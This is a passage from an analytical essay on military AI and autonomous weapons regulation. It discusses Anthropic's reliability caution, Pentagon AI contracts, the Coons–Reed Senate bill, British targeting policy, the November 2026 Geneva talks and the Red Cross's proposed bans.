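Anthropic's claim is plausible, but the company's statements contain no error rates. Its caution fits Richard and colleagues' findings that agents built on language models are difficult to test. The claim is also narrower than the public argument suggests, because Amodei was writing about the largest general-purpose models. A drone that looks for trucks uses a small recogniser trained for that job, so his statement doesn't show whether such a drone is reliable.

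A language model's errors can cause harm even when the model doesn't decide whether to fire. Claude reportedly helped rank targets in the war against Iran, which began two days after Amodei's statement. Anthropic's exceptions allowed this because people still approved the attacks.

Good Morning America (2026) reported in early May that the Pentagon had signed deals with OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not with Anthropic. The Pentagon said the deals would help it combine data, understand situations and support decisions. It was already using Claude for most of these jobs, so OpenAI's deal doesn't show that OpenAI considers its models reliable enough to choose targets and fire. The new suppliers let the Pentagon work around Anthropic's objection without testing whether it was correct.

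### A bill to turn policy into law

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put much of the Pentagon's review procedure into law. Only Congress could then change those parts, whereas a secretary of defense can rewrite a directive. The first review would come before prototyping, so experimental weapons would no longer escape it. The bill would also require the operational test office to make sure that every covered weapon, however the department bought it, works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This would add a lot of work for the office, which the Pentagon has just cut.

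Each approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" versions of the weapon. How far an approval extends depends largely on whether a retrained recogniser counts as similar. The bill partly deals with this by requiring tests after later changes to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

The bill would ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and the use of lethal autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It keeps most of the existing exemptions but widens the one for supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks. That exemption no longer mentions bases or crewed vehicles, so it could apply to interceptors that defend almost anything.

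A new exemption covers weapons that no person watches continuously. The secretary could use one if a review found it safer and more reliable for its task than the approved alternatives with human supervision, and if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. The exemption treats human supervision as a way to reduce mistakes, so the army may leave it out if a machine makes fewer mistakes without it. Arkin and other defenders of autonomous weapons have long wanted supervision to be treated this way.

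The comparison would be hard to make. Suppose a supervised weapon wrongly attacks once in 1,000 trials and an unsupervised one once in 2,000. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 47,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bill doesn't say how much evidence is enough, so an optimistic secretary could rely on a simulation or a few hundred trials. The committees' right to object would then be the main protection, and its usefulness would depend on whether they saw the test results.

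The bill would also place both reviews under the head of research and engineering, who now oversees the Pentagon's central AI office. The same official would be responsible for both promoting military AI and deciding whether it is ready. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

### Britain and human target choice

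Britain has joined the protocol, so it has to comply with Articles 36 and 57. Its 2022 policy on military AI also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising a weapon while it operates or by setting its limits beforehand.

The British debate is over whether a person should still have to choose each target. Those who would drop that requirement argue that an enemy who jams the radio link can defeat any weapon that needs a person's approval. They can add that the 2022 policy already lets people exercise control in advance. Their opponents answer that limits set in advance can't account for a bus that turns up an hour later, and that "context-appropriate" is vague enough to justify almost any arrangement.

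Under the British military manual, as Sari quotes it, anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, is responsible for taking precautions. If nobody chooses the individual target, that responsibility falls on those who set the weapon's limits and decided to launch it. Removing human choice of individual targets would therefore require better records of why those people thought the weapon was reliable enough for the place and time of the attack.

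### What happened in Geneva

Governments could agree on a common minimum standard through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, produced a two-year mandate to draft an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

Around 100 countries, the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross wanted binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations. In Geneva, however, all 128 parties to the convention had to agree, so one objection was enough to block negotiations.

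Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold isn't neutral, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree that Russia led the resistance.

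The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules, although diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation, unlike Russia's, looked for a compromise. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, states that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. Both statements can be true if some governments preferred voluntary rules but would accept a protocol as a compromise.

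Some opponents argued that existing law is enough. States that own defensive guns and homing missiles also worried that a broad treaty could restrict weapons they already use lawfully. Activists suspect that the countries developing autonomous weapons simply want to avoid restrictions. All three reasons may be true at once, and governments don't have to disclose the third.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves too much to each government's judgement. It doesn't specify how reliable a weapon must be, how long it may search, or whether it may target people. Governments have struggled to agree on even a modest rule about human checks. RBC-Ukraine reports that in September American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing a draft, and removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

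### Banning unpredictable weapons

The Red Cross has made the most developed proposal for what a treaty should contain. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. It would limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military however they are being used (ICRC, 2026). A bridge or a phone mast becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which may change while a weapon is searching for a target.

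The rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature is fairly easy to apply, because an inspector could check a weapon's target list and training images. It would have ruled out the drone at Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators believe, its software was looking for propane tanks. It would also make a weapon trained to find soldiers illegal, even if the weapon never made a mistake. Critics can object that this would protect enemy fighters whom a soldier may lawfully shoot. The Red Cross would have to answer that machines aren't reliable enough at telling fighters from civilians or recognizing when someone is surrendering.

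The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to define. A weapon that keeps learning after launch would clearly risk being banned. A recogniser that stays fixed is perfectly predictable in one sense, because it always gives the same answer to the same picture, but nobody can list its answers to all the pictures it might be given. If "unpredictable" means that a surprise is possible at all, the ban covers every weapon that uses a neural network, but if it means that surprises are not rare enough, somebody has to specify how rare they must be and in what conditions.

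A treaty could require each state to set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks for each weapon before testing begins, state the conditions in which that rate applies, and use the weapon only in those conditions. States would resist sharing their test results, because an enemy could use a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails to defeat it. Delegates were already struggling to agree on much weaker wording in early 2026, when some complained that the text no longer included agreed language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

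Countries that want binding rules could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. No single state could then block it, and the text could be much stricter. But the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might also bind mostly countries that don't build them. Its supporters would have to hope that it still made the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.
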